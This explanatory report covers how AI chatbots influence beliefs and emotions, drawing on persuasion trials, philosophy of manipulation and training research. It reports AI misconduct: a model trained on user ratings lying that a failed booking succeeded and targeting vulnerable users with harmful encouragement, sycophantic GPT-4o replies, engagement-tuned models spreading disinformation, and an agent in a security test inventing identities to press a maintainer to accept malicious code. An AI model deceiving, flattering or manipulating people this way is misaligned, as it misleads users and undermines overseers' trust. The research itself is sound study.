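# How AI systems can manipulate emotions and beliefs: persuasion, grief and dreams

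## How AI systems come to influence beliefs and emotions

A chatbot is a computer program that holds conversations in ordinary language. People use chatbots to look things up, draft letters, and talk about politics, illness, love and bereavement. The replies can change what people believe, feel and do. Persuasion is any communication meant to have such an effect. Manipulation is a narrower term for influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason about a choice. Researchers have measured how persuasive chatbots are in trials with thousands of participants. Studies of chatbots and mourning are mostly small, and the idea that an AI system could influence people through their dreams rests mostly on inference from sleep research.

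AI chatbots have a very large audience. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, over 100 million of them paying, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Google reports a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, and Meta claimed more than a billion a month for its assistant in autumn 2025. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* gives both figures and warns against comparing monthly counts with weekly ones. The longer people have ChatGPT, the more often they use it and the more kinds of task they use it for, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

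ChatGPT has so many users that even a rare problem involves a lot of people. OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations in 2025 and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) puts that at 560,000 people. The figure doesn't measure how many of them the chatbot had made worse.

### How training can reward influence

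A chatbot runs on a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given some text, the function assigns a probability to every word or fragment that could come next. Engineers train the model on an enormous body of writing, adjusting the numbers until it predicts well. To produce a reply, the program picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and runs the function again. A model with only this training will continue a sermon or a swindler's letter equally well. Its training text contains many examples of people consoling, flattering and arguing with one another.

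OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how further training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Engineers first fine-tune the model on example answers written by people or older models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and engineers update the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Their relative weights shape the finished model's behaviour.

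This training procedure can teach a system to influence people even if nobody intends it to, because some of the signals are human reactions. A reply can earn a good rating by solving a person's problem or just by making the person feel helped, and the update strengthens whatever earned the rating.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, using an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version was markedly sycophantic, in that it agreed with and flattered users at the expense of good advice. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. In an early assessment, the company said it believed that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The assessment doesn't separate the effect of the ratings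 from that of the other changes.

Training a model on user ratings can teach it to deceive users or encourage harmful behavior. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small model that had already had safety training and had it talk with users simulated by other language models. The simulated users rated the replies, the researchers trained the model on the ratings, and the cycle began again. In one setting, the model acted as a booking assistant whose booking tool failed out of the user's sight. Admitting the error drew bad ratings, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, users in a therapy-like chat talked about drugs, theft or violence and gave good ratings to encouraging replies, so the model learned to give them.

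The researchers then changed the mix of therapy users so that only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from cues in their background and treated nearly everyone else properly. Its harmful behaviour would barely show up in an average over all users.

The experiment used simulated people and small models, and the researchers concede that one of their settings was unrealistic. The results show that approval ratings can teach a model to manipulate, but not how often commercial training does so.

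Companies also measure success by things other than approval, such as time spent, return visits and sales. The designers of Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft in Asia, explicitly optimised it for the number of conversational turns per session. It reached 23, compared with nine in text conversations between humans, according to *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of persuasion by AI. Such a target could reward troubling messages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) finds that, in the logs it analyses, conversations continued more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are correlations, and people already absorbed in a chat may invite such messages.

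El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested the incentive directly, again in simulation, by tuning models to win over an audience. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. The increase in disinformation may look large because it started from a low base, and simulated audiences may be easier to win over with falsehoods than real ones.

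### What memory, voice and constant availability add

A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next. Products add memory by storing notes or past exchanges and feeding them back to the model as text. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) reviews research finding that references to earlier conversations make a chat more personal and supportive. The stored text can also reveal that a user is lonely or easily led, the kind of cue the model in the 2% experiment learned to use. OpenAI has seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

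When OpenAI gave outside testers a voice mode in 2024 that sighed and paused for breath, some of them told it "I'll miss you" at the end. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people through a month of daily use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that voice, which had looked like an obvious danger, made no difference to users' mental and social outcomes. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes, which could mean that heavy use harms people or that people in trouble use it heavily.

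Chatbots are also always available. Human conversations have natural stopping points, and therapists leave intervals between sessions so that patients can practise coping on their own. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that a product designed to prolong contact works against both. One participant in that study recalled having to tell the chatbot to shut up. Newer products can also start contact themselves, so closing the chat window does not necessarily end the exchange. OpenAI's "dots", personal agents introduced in September 2026, run all the time and alert users to changes in their mail and calendars without a prompt. Mediasat describes them as help with errands and does not mention persuasion.

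### Three sources of manipulative influence

The remedies for AI influence depend on who or what is behind it. In the simplest case, a person or organisation uses an AI system to influence other people, such as when a campaign has a chatbot exchange text messages with voters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations are already using AI to hold two-way conversations. It is less clear how much such operations sway people. The paper notes that its own experiments relied on a median of 14 minutes of sustained chat, which is hard to get from people outside a paid survey.

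The influence can also come from a company whose product earns more when users stay or buy. The GPT‑4o update is the best-documented example. Before the release, OpenAI gave candidate versions to some of its users and compared the results. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the winning version and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to validate people and keep them talking, but the company released it anyway. So a company that chooses between versions by a measure such as the return rate can end up releasing a chatbot that is too eager to keep users talking, even if no engineer trained it to be.

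None of this establishes that OpenAI set out to manipulate anyone. Its spokesperson said the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. That is partly fair, since people do return to useful tools, but a return rate can't distinguish usefulness from manipulation. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That seems a better target, though it still measures how pleased people are.

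The most speculative source of influence is a model that pursues an aim of its own. "Aim" here means behaviour that steers towards an outcome nobody asked for, and need not imply feelings or consciousness. The usual fear is that a model will persuade its human auditors to approve it when they should not. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the concerns about persuasive AI but do not claim that anyone has seen it happen.

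In July 2026, during a test of hacking skill at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, an AI agent (a model that can act through software tools) tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer noticed and refused. Across 122 runs, the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. An AI system has therefore tried to manipulate a real person without being instructed to. But the agent was trying to solve the challenge the testers had set, by means they had not allowed, and there is no sign that it had a lasting aim of its own. According to the institute's technical paper, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, it is unclear how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real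 people, and there is no known resulting harm.

AI systems can also influence beliefs without anyone intending it. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced, after long conversations with the company's language model LaMDA, that it was sentient. Google had not wanted to convince him of this, and it put him on leave. *Artificial Influence* counts the episode as inadvertent persuasion, so its definition does not require intent.

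### How researchers measure influence

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can persuade people to support a lower speed limit in towns. They ask 1,000 people to rate their agreement with the proposal from 0 to 100. Half of them, chosen at random, then talk with a chatbot instructed to argue for the limit. The other half, the control group, talk with a chatbot about cooking. Afterwards everyone rates their agreement again.

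| Invented example | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Chat about the speed limit | 50 | 60 |
| Chat about cooking | 50 | 52 |

The effect is 60 − 52 = 8 percentage points rather than 10, because the cooking group rose by two points without hearing any arguments. Answering the question twice may have made people think, or they may have guessed what the researchers hoped for. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups, so eight points is the best estimate of what the arguments did. Researchers add a margin of error, say 6 to 10 points. If that range included zero, chance alone could explain the result. Hackenburg and colleagues used this design in their trials on political attitudes, with ten British policy questions and a control chat on a non-political subject. Their calculation also adjusts for each person's first rating.

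An average shift of eight points could mean that everyone moved a little, or that a tenth of the group moved by 80 points and the rest did not move at all. It does not mean that eight people in a hundred changed sides. The size of the effect also depends on when it is measured. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants again five to ten months later, an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

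The number also measures only efficacy, or how far the conversation moved people. It would be the same whether the chatbot had cited real accident statistics or made them up. To measure propensity, or how often a model resorts to manipulative tactics, researchers have to count those tactics separately in the transcripts. Experiments on feelings and memories can use the same design, replacing the agreement scale with a loneliness questionnaire or a recall test.

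A change in attitude may not change behaviour. Someone whose support for the lower speed limit rises from 20 to 30 still opposes it, and someone whose support rises from 85 to 95 would probably have backed it anyway. Acting also takes time or money, and the chance to act may come months later, when the effect has faded. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which the effects of AI on attitudes and on behaviour were unrelated. They therefore ran a separate trial that gave people a £1 bonus and recorded how much of it they donated to charity, which measured real behaviour, though with little money at stake. In the invented example, the researchers could ask both groups to sign a real petition for the lower limit and count the signatures.

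## What separates manipulation from persuasion

Counting signatures on such a petition would not show whether the chatbot had reasoned with people or manipulated them. Telling the difference takes a definition of manipulation, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Four invented cases help to show where their definitions diverge:

- A chatbot floods a user with true facts in favour of a policy and leaves out every fact against it.
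- A user says goodbye to a companion chatbot, a program designed for friendship or romance. It replies that it will miss her, and she stays.
- A deadbot, which is a chatbot that imitates a particular dead person, recommends a brand of tea to the dead woman's son. The tea company has paid for the mention.
- A device plays a sound to a sleeping man, who agreed to it the evening before, to strengthen his memory of some vocabulary.

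### Coercion, deception and nudging

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes two ways to influence a decision: changing a person's options or changing how the person understands them. In its example, the manager of a car dealership wants her staff to work late in summer. She can offer overtime pay, or argue that they would earn more commission because customers shop later on long days. Both are rational persuasion, because the staff can see what she is doing and are free to refuse. If she threatens their jobs, she coerces them by leaving only one acceptable option. They still understand their situation and could explain afterwards why they gave in.

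Now suppose she can't sack anyone, but the staff believe she can. She has deceived them, and on this view she has also manipulated them, because they are deciding on a false picture of their options. Susser and colleagues think nearly all deception is manipulation. But a manipulator can also use true facts, by dwelling on one that hardly matters or framing one misleadingly.

A nudge changes how options are presented without forbidding any or significantly changing the economic incentives. A cafeteria manager who puts the healthier food at eye level is nudging. Defenders of nudges point out that some food has to go at eye level. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the philosopher Robert Noggle replies that passengers on a crowded train can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out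 of the door just as it closes.

Susser and colleagues call a nudge manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness in how people decide. By this definition, a nutrition label is not manipulative. They are less sure about Minnesota, which told its residents that 90% of them pay their taxes. The figure was true, but the purpose of announcing it may have been hidden.

### Four accounts of manipulation

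The common view that manipulation bypasses reason is too narrow if taken literally as a definition. It would cover subliminal advertising, if that worked as people imagine, but not nagging, flattery or guilt trips, which all leave the target able to think. Counting any influence that isn't rational is far too broad, because that would include dressing up for a job interview. Dressing up gives the employer almost no evidence about the candidate, but few people would call it manipulation.

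Some philosophers distinguish manipulation from persuasion by the damage it does to the target's reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimo Renzo holds that a manipulator uses the target's reasoning to undermine the target's own efforts to respond to reasons. It is hard to say which reasons count, because a person's moral reasons can differ from their prudential ones, and both can differ from the reasons the person recognises.

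Noggle's account, first published in 1996, holds that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone's mental states fall short of these standards. For Noggle, the manipulator must see them as falling short, so a sincere fanatic who spreads a groundless fear that he shares is not manipulating his listeners. Other philosophers use an objective standard, which would count the fanatic as a manipulator.

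Nagging and peer pressure are difficult cases for this account because they don't have to produce any faulty belief or feeling. In 2025 Noggle proposed that such pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, which is also a kind of mistake. He concedes in his encyclopedia entry that this may not convince everyone.

Susser and colleagues think Noggle has picked out the wrong feature. Imagine a martini lover who ought not to drink. His friends openly put martinis in front of him until he gives in. They have given him a desire he would be better off without, but he saw what they were doing, so they haven't manipulated him. Other friends, who want him to drink less, post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know he will see them. He decides to stay sober without knowing they planned it. He has made a better decision, but they have manipulated him.

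Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. It works without a person's conscious awareness, or it undermines the assumptions people normally rely on to work out what is influencing them. Manipulators typically target a particular person and exploit that person's vulnerabilities, but influence can be manipulative without either, as long as it is hidden. An influence can also be hidden because people don't know its real purpose. For example, smokers understand roughly why cigarette packets carry graphic warnings, but if it emerged that the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to put the warnings there, smokers could rightly feel manipulated.

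Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that some manipulation is open. He borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father, Mike, doesn't want his daughter Janice to visit New York. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels terrible and cancels. Mike hides nothing, yet most people would call this ordinary guilt trip manipulative. Susser and colleagues accept that, on their view, open guilt trips aren't manipulation. They count as coercion if the target can't resist, and if she can, she has been moved by bad reasons. This position is consistent, but it excludes one of the most familiar uses of the word "manipulation".

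Klenk also objects that, on the hidden-influence view, whether manipulation took place depends on how alert the target is. If a buyer sees through a salesman's appeal to his pride, the salesman has not manipulated him. This objection seems weaker, because Susser and colleagues can still condemn the salesman's method. They think manipulation has to succeed to count as manipulation, just as a lie has to be believed to deceive someone, but they call methods likely to manipulate people "manipulative practices".

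Klenk instead proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A person acts manipulatively if he tries to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether his method reveals to her any reasons she may have for it. For example, a car salesman may believe that a buyer has excellent reasons to buy a car, but he is still manipulative if he would flatter the buyer whether or not the flattery revealed those reasons. Parents often influence small children this way, and Klenk suspects that this is often permissible.

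### How the accounts judge the four cases

None of these philosophers wrote about the four cases, so the verdicts below are this report's applications of their definitions. For these verdicts, the influencer is the company or person running the system.

| Case | Bypassing reason (strict reading) | Faulty mental state | Hidden influence | Careless influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True but one-sided facts | No | Yes, if the sender thinks they give a distorted picture | Yes, if the user takes the chatbot for neutral | Yes, if the sender wants only what works |
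| "I'll miss you" | No | Yes, if the sender thinks the guilt is unwarranted | Yes, if the purpose is hidden | Yes, if the sender wants only to keep her there |
| Deadbot and tea | No | Yes, if it plants a belief the sender knows is false | Yes, if the son doesn't know about the payment | Yes, if the sender wants only the sale |
| Sound during sleep | Yes | No, if the memory is accurate | No, if he knew the real purpose | Unclear |

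On the hidden-influence view, whether the one-sided facts are manipulative depends on what the user knows, so a campaign could avoid the charge by labelling its chatbot an advocate. On Klenk's view, the label makes no difference. The campaign was careless if it tested hundreds of facts and kept whichever moved opinion most, without caring whether they were good reasons. That seems harsh if the facts happen to be good reasons, since an honest persuader would have given the user the same ones, but the campaign would have sent bad reasons just as readily.

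The farewell resembles Janice's guilt trip. A user who can tell that the message is meant to keep her talking isn't a victim of hidden influence. But she may not know that the company chose the wording because it makes people stay longer.

*Artificial Influence* describes a case similar to the deadbot one, in which a user asks a virtual romantic partner what to have for dinner and it names a restaurant that pays for mentions. Labeling the suggestion as an advertisement may not stop it from being manipulative, because an example from Klenk suggests that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. Zaire, an expert in online marketing, starts to see advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why they are there and tries to ignore them, yet she begins to doubt her plan not to have children. Similarly, a grieving son could read the label on a deadbot's advertisement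 and still take it as his mother's advice.

The sound played during sleep is the only one of the four cases that clearly bypasses reason, because a sleeping man cannot deliberate. It is still probably the least troubling, because he did his reasoning the evening before. A test that looks only at the moment of influence would miss that. It would also miss that nobody has concealed the sound from him, even though he doesn't notice it when it plays. Klenk similarly remarks that a patient may not attend to what a nurse does during an operation, and that this doesn't make the nurse manipulative.

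Klenk's formal definition is harder to apply here. A sound reveals no reasons, and whoever plays it knows that. Read literally, the definition counts playing the sound as manipulation, though perhaps a permissible kind. A defender could reply that the method includes the explanation given the evening before, which did reveal the reasons. What the person agreed to then matters a great deal, and an agreement to rehearse vocabulary would not cover an advertising jingle.

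### When an appeal to emotion is manipulative

The farewell and the deadbot both work through feelings. There is a simple argument that any such appeal is manipulative:

1. Rational persuasion moves people only by reasons and evidence.
2. An emotion is neither a reason nor evidence.
3. So an appeal to emotion moves people by something other than reasons.
4. Any influence of that kind that stops short of force is manipulation.
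5. So an appeal to emotion is manipulation.

Premise 4 has counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions graphic portrayals of what can happen to people who text while driving, which may tell the audience nothing new. It also mentions the Golden Rule, which asks people to imagine how it would feel to be treated the same way. It would be strange to call every such appeal manipulative.

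The deeper reply rejects premise 2, at least as a reason for suspicion. An emotion can fit the facts or not, much as a belief can be true or false. Fear fits a real danger, guilt fits a real wrong, and grief fits a real loss. A doctor who frightens a patient about a dangerous symptom may be helping him take it as seriously as he should. Without the fear, the patient might know the statistics and still do nothing. On this view, someone manipulates by stirring up an emotion that is unwarranted, or much stronger than the facts warrant.

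Noggle warns that letting emotions count as reasons doesn't settle which appeals are manipulative. People disagree about whether an emotion fits a situation. For example, Mike sincerely believes that Janice ought to feel extremely guilty about a trip that worries her parents. By Noggle's 1996 standard, which depends on what the influencer believes, he isn't manipulating her. By an objective standard he may be, depending on how dangerous the trip is and how far an adult daughter is obliged to spare her parents worry.

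The emotion must not only fit the situation but also bear on the choice. Susser and colleagues describe a couple having a disagreement while one partner still feels guilty about something unrelated from the week before. The other subtly mentions it to wear down that partner's resolve. The guilt may be entirely deserved, but it has nothing to do with the disagreement. Similarly, the son's grief fits his mother's death and might properly move him to visit her sister or write his own will, but it is no reason to buy tea.

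The encyclopedia entry also describes a stricter rule for democratic persuasion from the political theorist Keith Dowding, that persuaders should not appeal to emotions they don't share. If chatbots feel nothing, any appeal to emotion would break this rule, even one made to warn someone about a gas leak. Fit and relevance are a better test for machines because both depend on the user's situation. Dowding's rule is still useful for judging the farewell "I'll miss you," which reports a feeling. If the chatbot has no such feeling, the user's guilt is based on a falsehood.

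### Manipulation without intent

The discussion so far assumed a company or campaign behind the chatbot, but training can also produce manipulative replies that nobody planned. Susser and colleagues would not call that manipulation, because they require the hidden influence to be intentional. They argue that people expect accidental influences on their choices but do not expect meddling. Noggle's account also concerns intentional influence, as Werner (2024) notes in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*.

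The requirement that manipulation be intentional is hard to defend even for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example from the philosopher Kate Manne, in which Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts look like an attempt to make them feel guilty, but she doesn't consciously intend this. The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks that aiming to get one's way and being reckless about how is enough for manipulation.

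Noggle then considers an algorithm that tests versions of a website and keeps whichever holds people's attention. It could settle on features that anyone would call manipulative if a designer had chosen them on purpose. OpenAI followed a similar process when it chose a GPT‑4o update that brought users back more often, though people made the final decision. Philosophers could stop requiring that manipulation be intentional, deny that such systems manipulate, or say that they do so only in a looser sense. They could also ask whether the designers were careless. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intent to a system based on the aims of its designers or users or the purpose of the product, or treating foreseeable harm as the law treats negligence.

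Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, break the question into four properties that researchers might be able to measure.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. To find such incentives, researchers can draw a causal diagram of the training set-up and look for a path from the system's action, through a change in the person, to the reward. For example, if engineers train a program that recommends posts to maximise clicks over many visits, one path runs through the user's future tastes, so the program has an incentive to shape them. It may never do so, for lack of data or ability. A system can also manipulate people without an incentive, by imitating manipulative text from the internet or by chance.

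Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if researchers can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition doesn't require the system to have a mind. Under one proposed test, a system intended an action if it took the action, could have done something else, and estimated that no alternative would have a better result. Researchers usually can't read those estimates out of a language model, but they can change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts in a way that preserves its influence.

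Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking people is an unreliable way to measure it, because they may misunderstand the system, and a question about influence can prompt them to say they were influenced. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a rough indicator of manipulation but warns that it fails for guilt trips.

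To judge whether an AI system has harmed someone, researchers have to estimate how that person would have changed without it. In an experiment, a control group provides this estimate. The person's state beforehand is a poor baseline because people change anyway, and many changes are good, such as learning something from the news.

These properties can be partly assessed in the therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users. Some of those users rewarded harmful encouragement, so the chatbot had an incentive to give it, and it learned to single those users out. That is some evidence of intent in Carroll and colleagues' sense, though a learned link between certain cues and certain replies would produce the same behavior. Covertness and harm are harder to judge because the users were simulated.

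An engineer could try to fix that chatbot by changing the rewards, without settling whether it had intended anything. Intent matters more for blame, and Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems even when those systems behave unpredictably.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, builds on a 2024 taxonomy by El-Sayed and co-authors and divides the harm of manipulation into two kinds. Process harm lies in the way the influence works, because manipulation is an attempt to subvert a person's ability to deliberate. Outcome harm occurs if the person's beliefs or behaviour then change in a way that damages their interests.

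Process harm and bad outcomes can occur separately. Suppose a chatbot invents a frightening story to get a man to see his doctor, who catches a disease early. The outcome is good, but there is still process harm. If a chatbot instead gives an honest account of an investment, including its risks, and the investment fails, the outcome is bad but there is no process harm.

Akbulut and colleagues use how often a model tries manipulative tactics as a proxy for process harm, and how effectively it changes beliefs and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. They call the second measure "persuasive efficacy" because a change of belief may be an improvement, and honest arguments may have contributed to it. They could not ethically cause serious harm in an experiment, so they looked for small effects. The European Union's ban on manipulative AI, by contrast, applies only where significant harm occurs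 or is likely. Counting tactics has the advantage that developers can do it before they release a model.

The claim that manipulation always involves process harm is partly a matter of definition, since Akbulut and colleagues use "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers avoid defining manipulation as wrong, and many innocent activities involve trickery, such as a footballer feinting to the left. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't even typically bad, because it includes the small manoeuvres that put insecure people at ease.

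There is still a good case for counting process harm separately. Noggle imagines a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. The friend probably did the right thing, but an honest way of doing it would have been better. A measure based only on outcomes would not distinguish the manipulation from an honest approach that had the same result.

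Failed attempts are harder to judge. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but he saw through it. Akbulut and colleagues hold that attempts can harm people regardless of their effect, but it is hard to say how this one harmed his reasoning. The attempt is better evidence of a risk to the next maintainer, who may be less careful.

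## Changing minds with arguments and information

Researchers have measured plain argument more thoroughly than any other way a chatbot might influence people. Their trials cover policies, candidates and conspiracy theories, and several teams have also fact-checked the chatbots' claims.

### AI against expert human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with skilled humans in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. The first three experiments measured attitudes to ten British policy proposals. Each participant was matched at random with an AI system, a human persuader or a control chatbot, without being told whether their partner was human. The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, were instructed to persuade by giving information.

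The researchers tried hard to find humans who could win. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth. They hired debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals and were paid for about eight hours of research. The researchers hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. The best performers in each of these groups could win up to £1,000.

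| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on attitudes (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The margin of error on each lead is about 1.5 points either way. The researchers estimated even the best individual human persuader in the first two experiments at 9.9 points, four points below the AI average. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked with an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% in the human groups.

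Coaching did not clearly make the debaters more persuasive. Forty-three of them practised for eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with it, read its instructions, see how much each of their own past conversations had changed the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasiveness rose by one point, which could be chance.

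In the fourth experiment, the donation trial, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI system, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. Compared with the control group, people gave 21.3 pence more after talking with the AI and 6.6 pence more after talking with a canvasser. The AI got more people to give and got larger gifts from those who did.

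These contests were all between strangers typing to each other. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or start a reply while they waited, as a real campaigner could. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that friends and doctors, whom people already trust, might do better than the hired persuaders, and that results may differ for speech.

### Why the number of claims matters

In the first experiment, the AI systems averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To see whether this explained the gap in persuasiveness, the researchers held some AI systems to about 55 words a message and made them wait about 92 seconds before each reply. The restricted AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI and tied with the coached debaters. People chatted with it for almost as many turns, so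 the drop wasn't simply due to people getting bored and leaving.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this result to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. A system that writes long messages quickly can make more claims. The ordinary AI made about 37 per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. If the claims persuade people, slowing the AI should mainly make the chat less informative, and it did. Ratings of the partner's arguments and of how much people had learned each fell by nearly 12 points, while ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by six or seven.

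The account also predicts that claims should persuade whether a human or an AI makes them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. The effect rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the number of claims, whether from five to ten or from 20 to 40. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between humans and AI.

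One result fits less well. The increase the researchers report suggests that the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they matched a slowed AI that made 12. Either the debaters had some other skill that made up the difference, or each of the slowed AI's claims was less persuasive. Slowing the AI also changed its speed, message length and number of claims together, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the claims. In a separate analysis, however, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count did.

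Nobody knows why messages with more claims are more persuasive. Each claim may add a little support, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Both explanations are compatible with rational persuasion. But people may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. In that case a chatbot could persuade people by listing many weak points, which looks much more like manipulation.

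Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and counting only the accurate claims predicted the results less well than counting all of them. Participants didn't seem to notice the false claims. The correlation between the share of a partner's claims that were false and the feeling that the partner had "lied or made things up" was 0.05, where zero means no relationship. Participants felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

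Part of the reason is probably that people have little time to consider each claim. The median chat lasted 14 minutes, and at that length 37 claims leave about 23 seconds for each, including the time it takes to read and reply. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to think of objections. Most people also don't know the statistics they would need to recognize a false claim.

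### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

The instruction to persuade with information came from earlier trials, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They varied the model's size, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the user.

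Larger models were slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Among the commercial models, the researchers found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness, because the companies had trained them so differently after the first stage of learning to predict text. Two versions of GPT‑4o, thought to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

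They also trained models specifically to persuade. Using 56,283 conversations, they built a second model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of two openly available models. The smaller one, a Llama model with eight billion parameters, went from about six points to nine and became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT‑4o. Anyone with modest equipment could do something similar, and no company could then shut down the resulting chatbot. The method added only about 0.6 points to commercial models. Training a model to imitate the most persuasive past conversations made no clear difference.

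Of eight sets of instructions, the one that asked for facts and evidence worked best. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than the bare instruction: moral reframing, which recasts an argument to suit the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and personal stories.

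The chatbots tended to become less accurate as they became more persuasive. Overall, a fact-checking model rated 81% of their claims as accurate, and its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the newer GPT‑4o was instructed to use information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average condition.

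In the trials, a model that researchers told to make up information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author, suspects that chatbots also fabricate without being told to, because under pressure to supply more and more facts they eventually run out of true ones (interviewed in Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). If he is right, a campaign that tunes a chatbot purely for persuasion will spread falsehoods even if it doesn't ask for them.

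### Voters in three countries

Opinions about a policy may be easier to change than support for a candidate. Hause Lin and co-authors tested AI persuasion about candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia.

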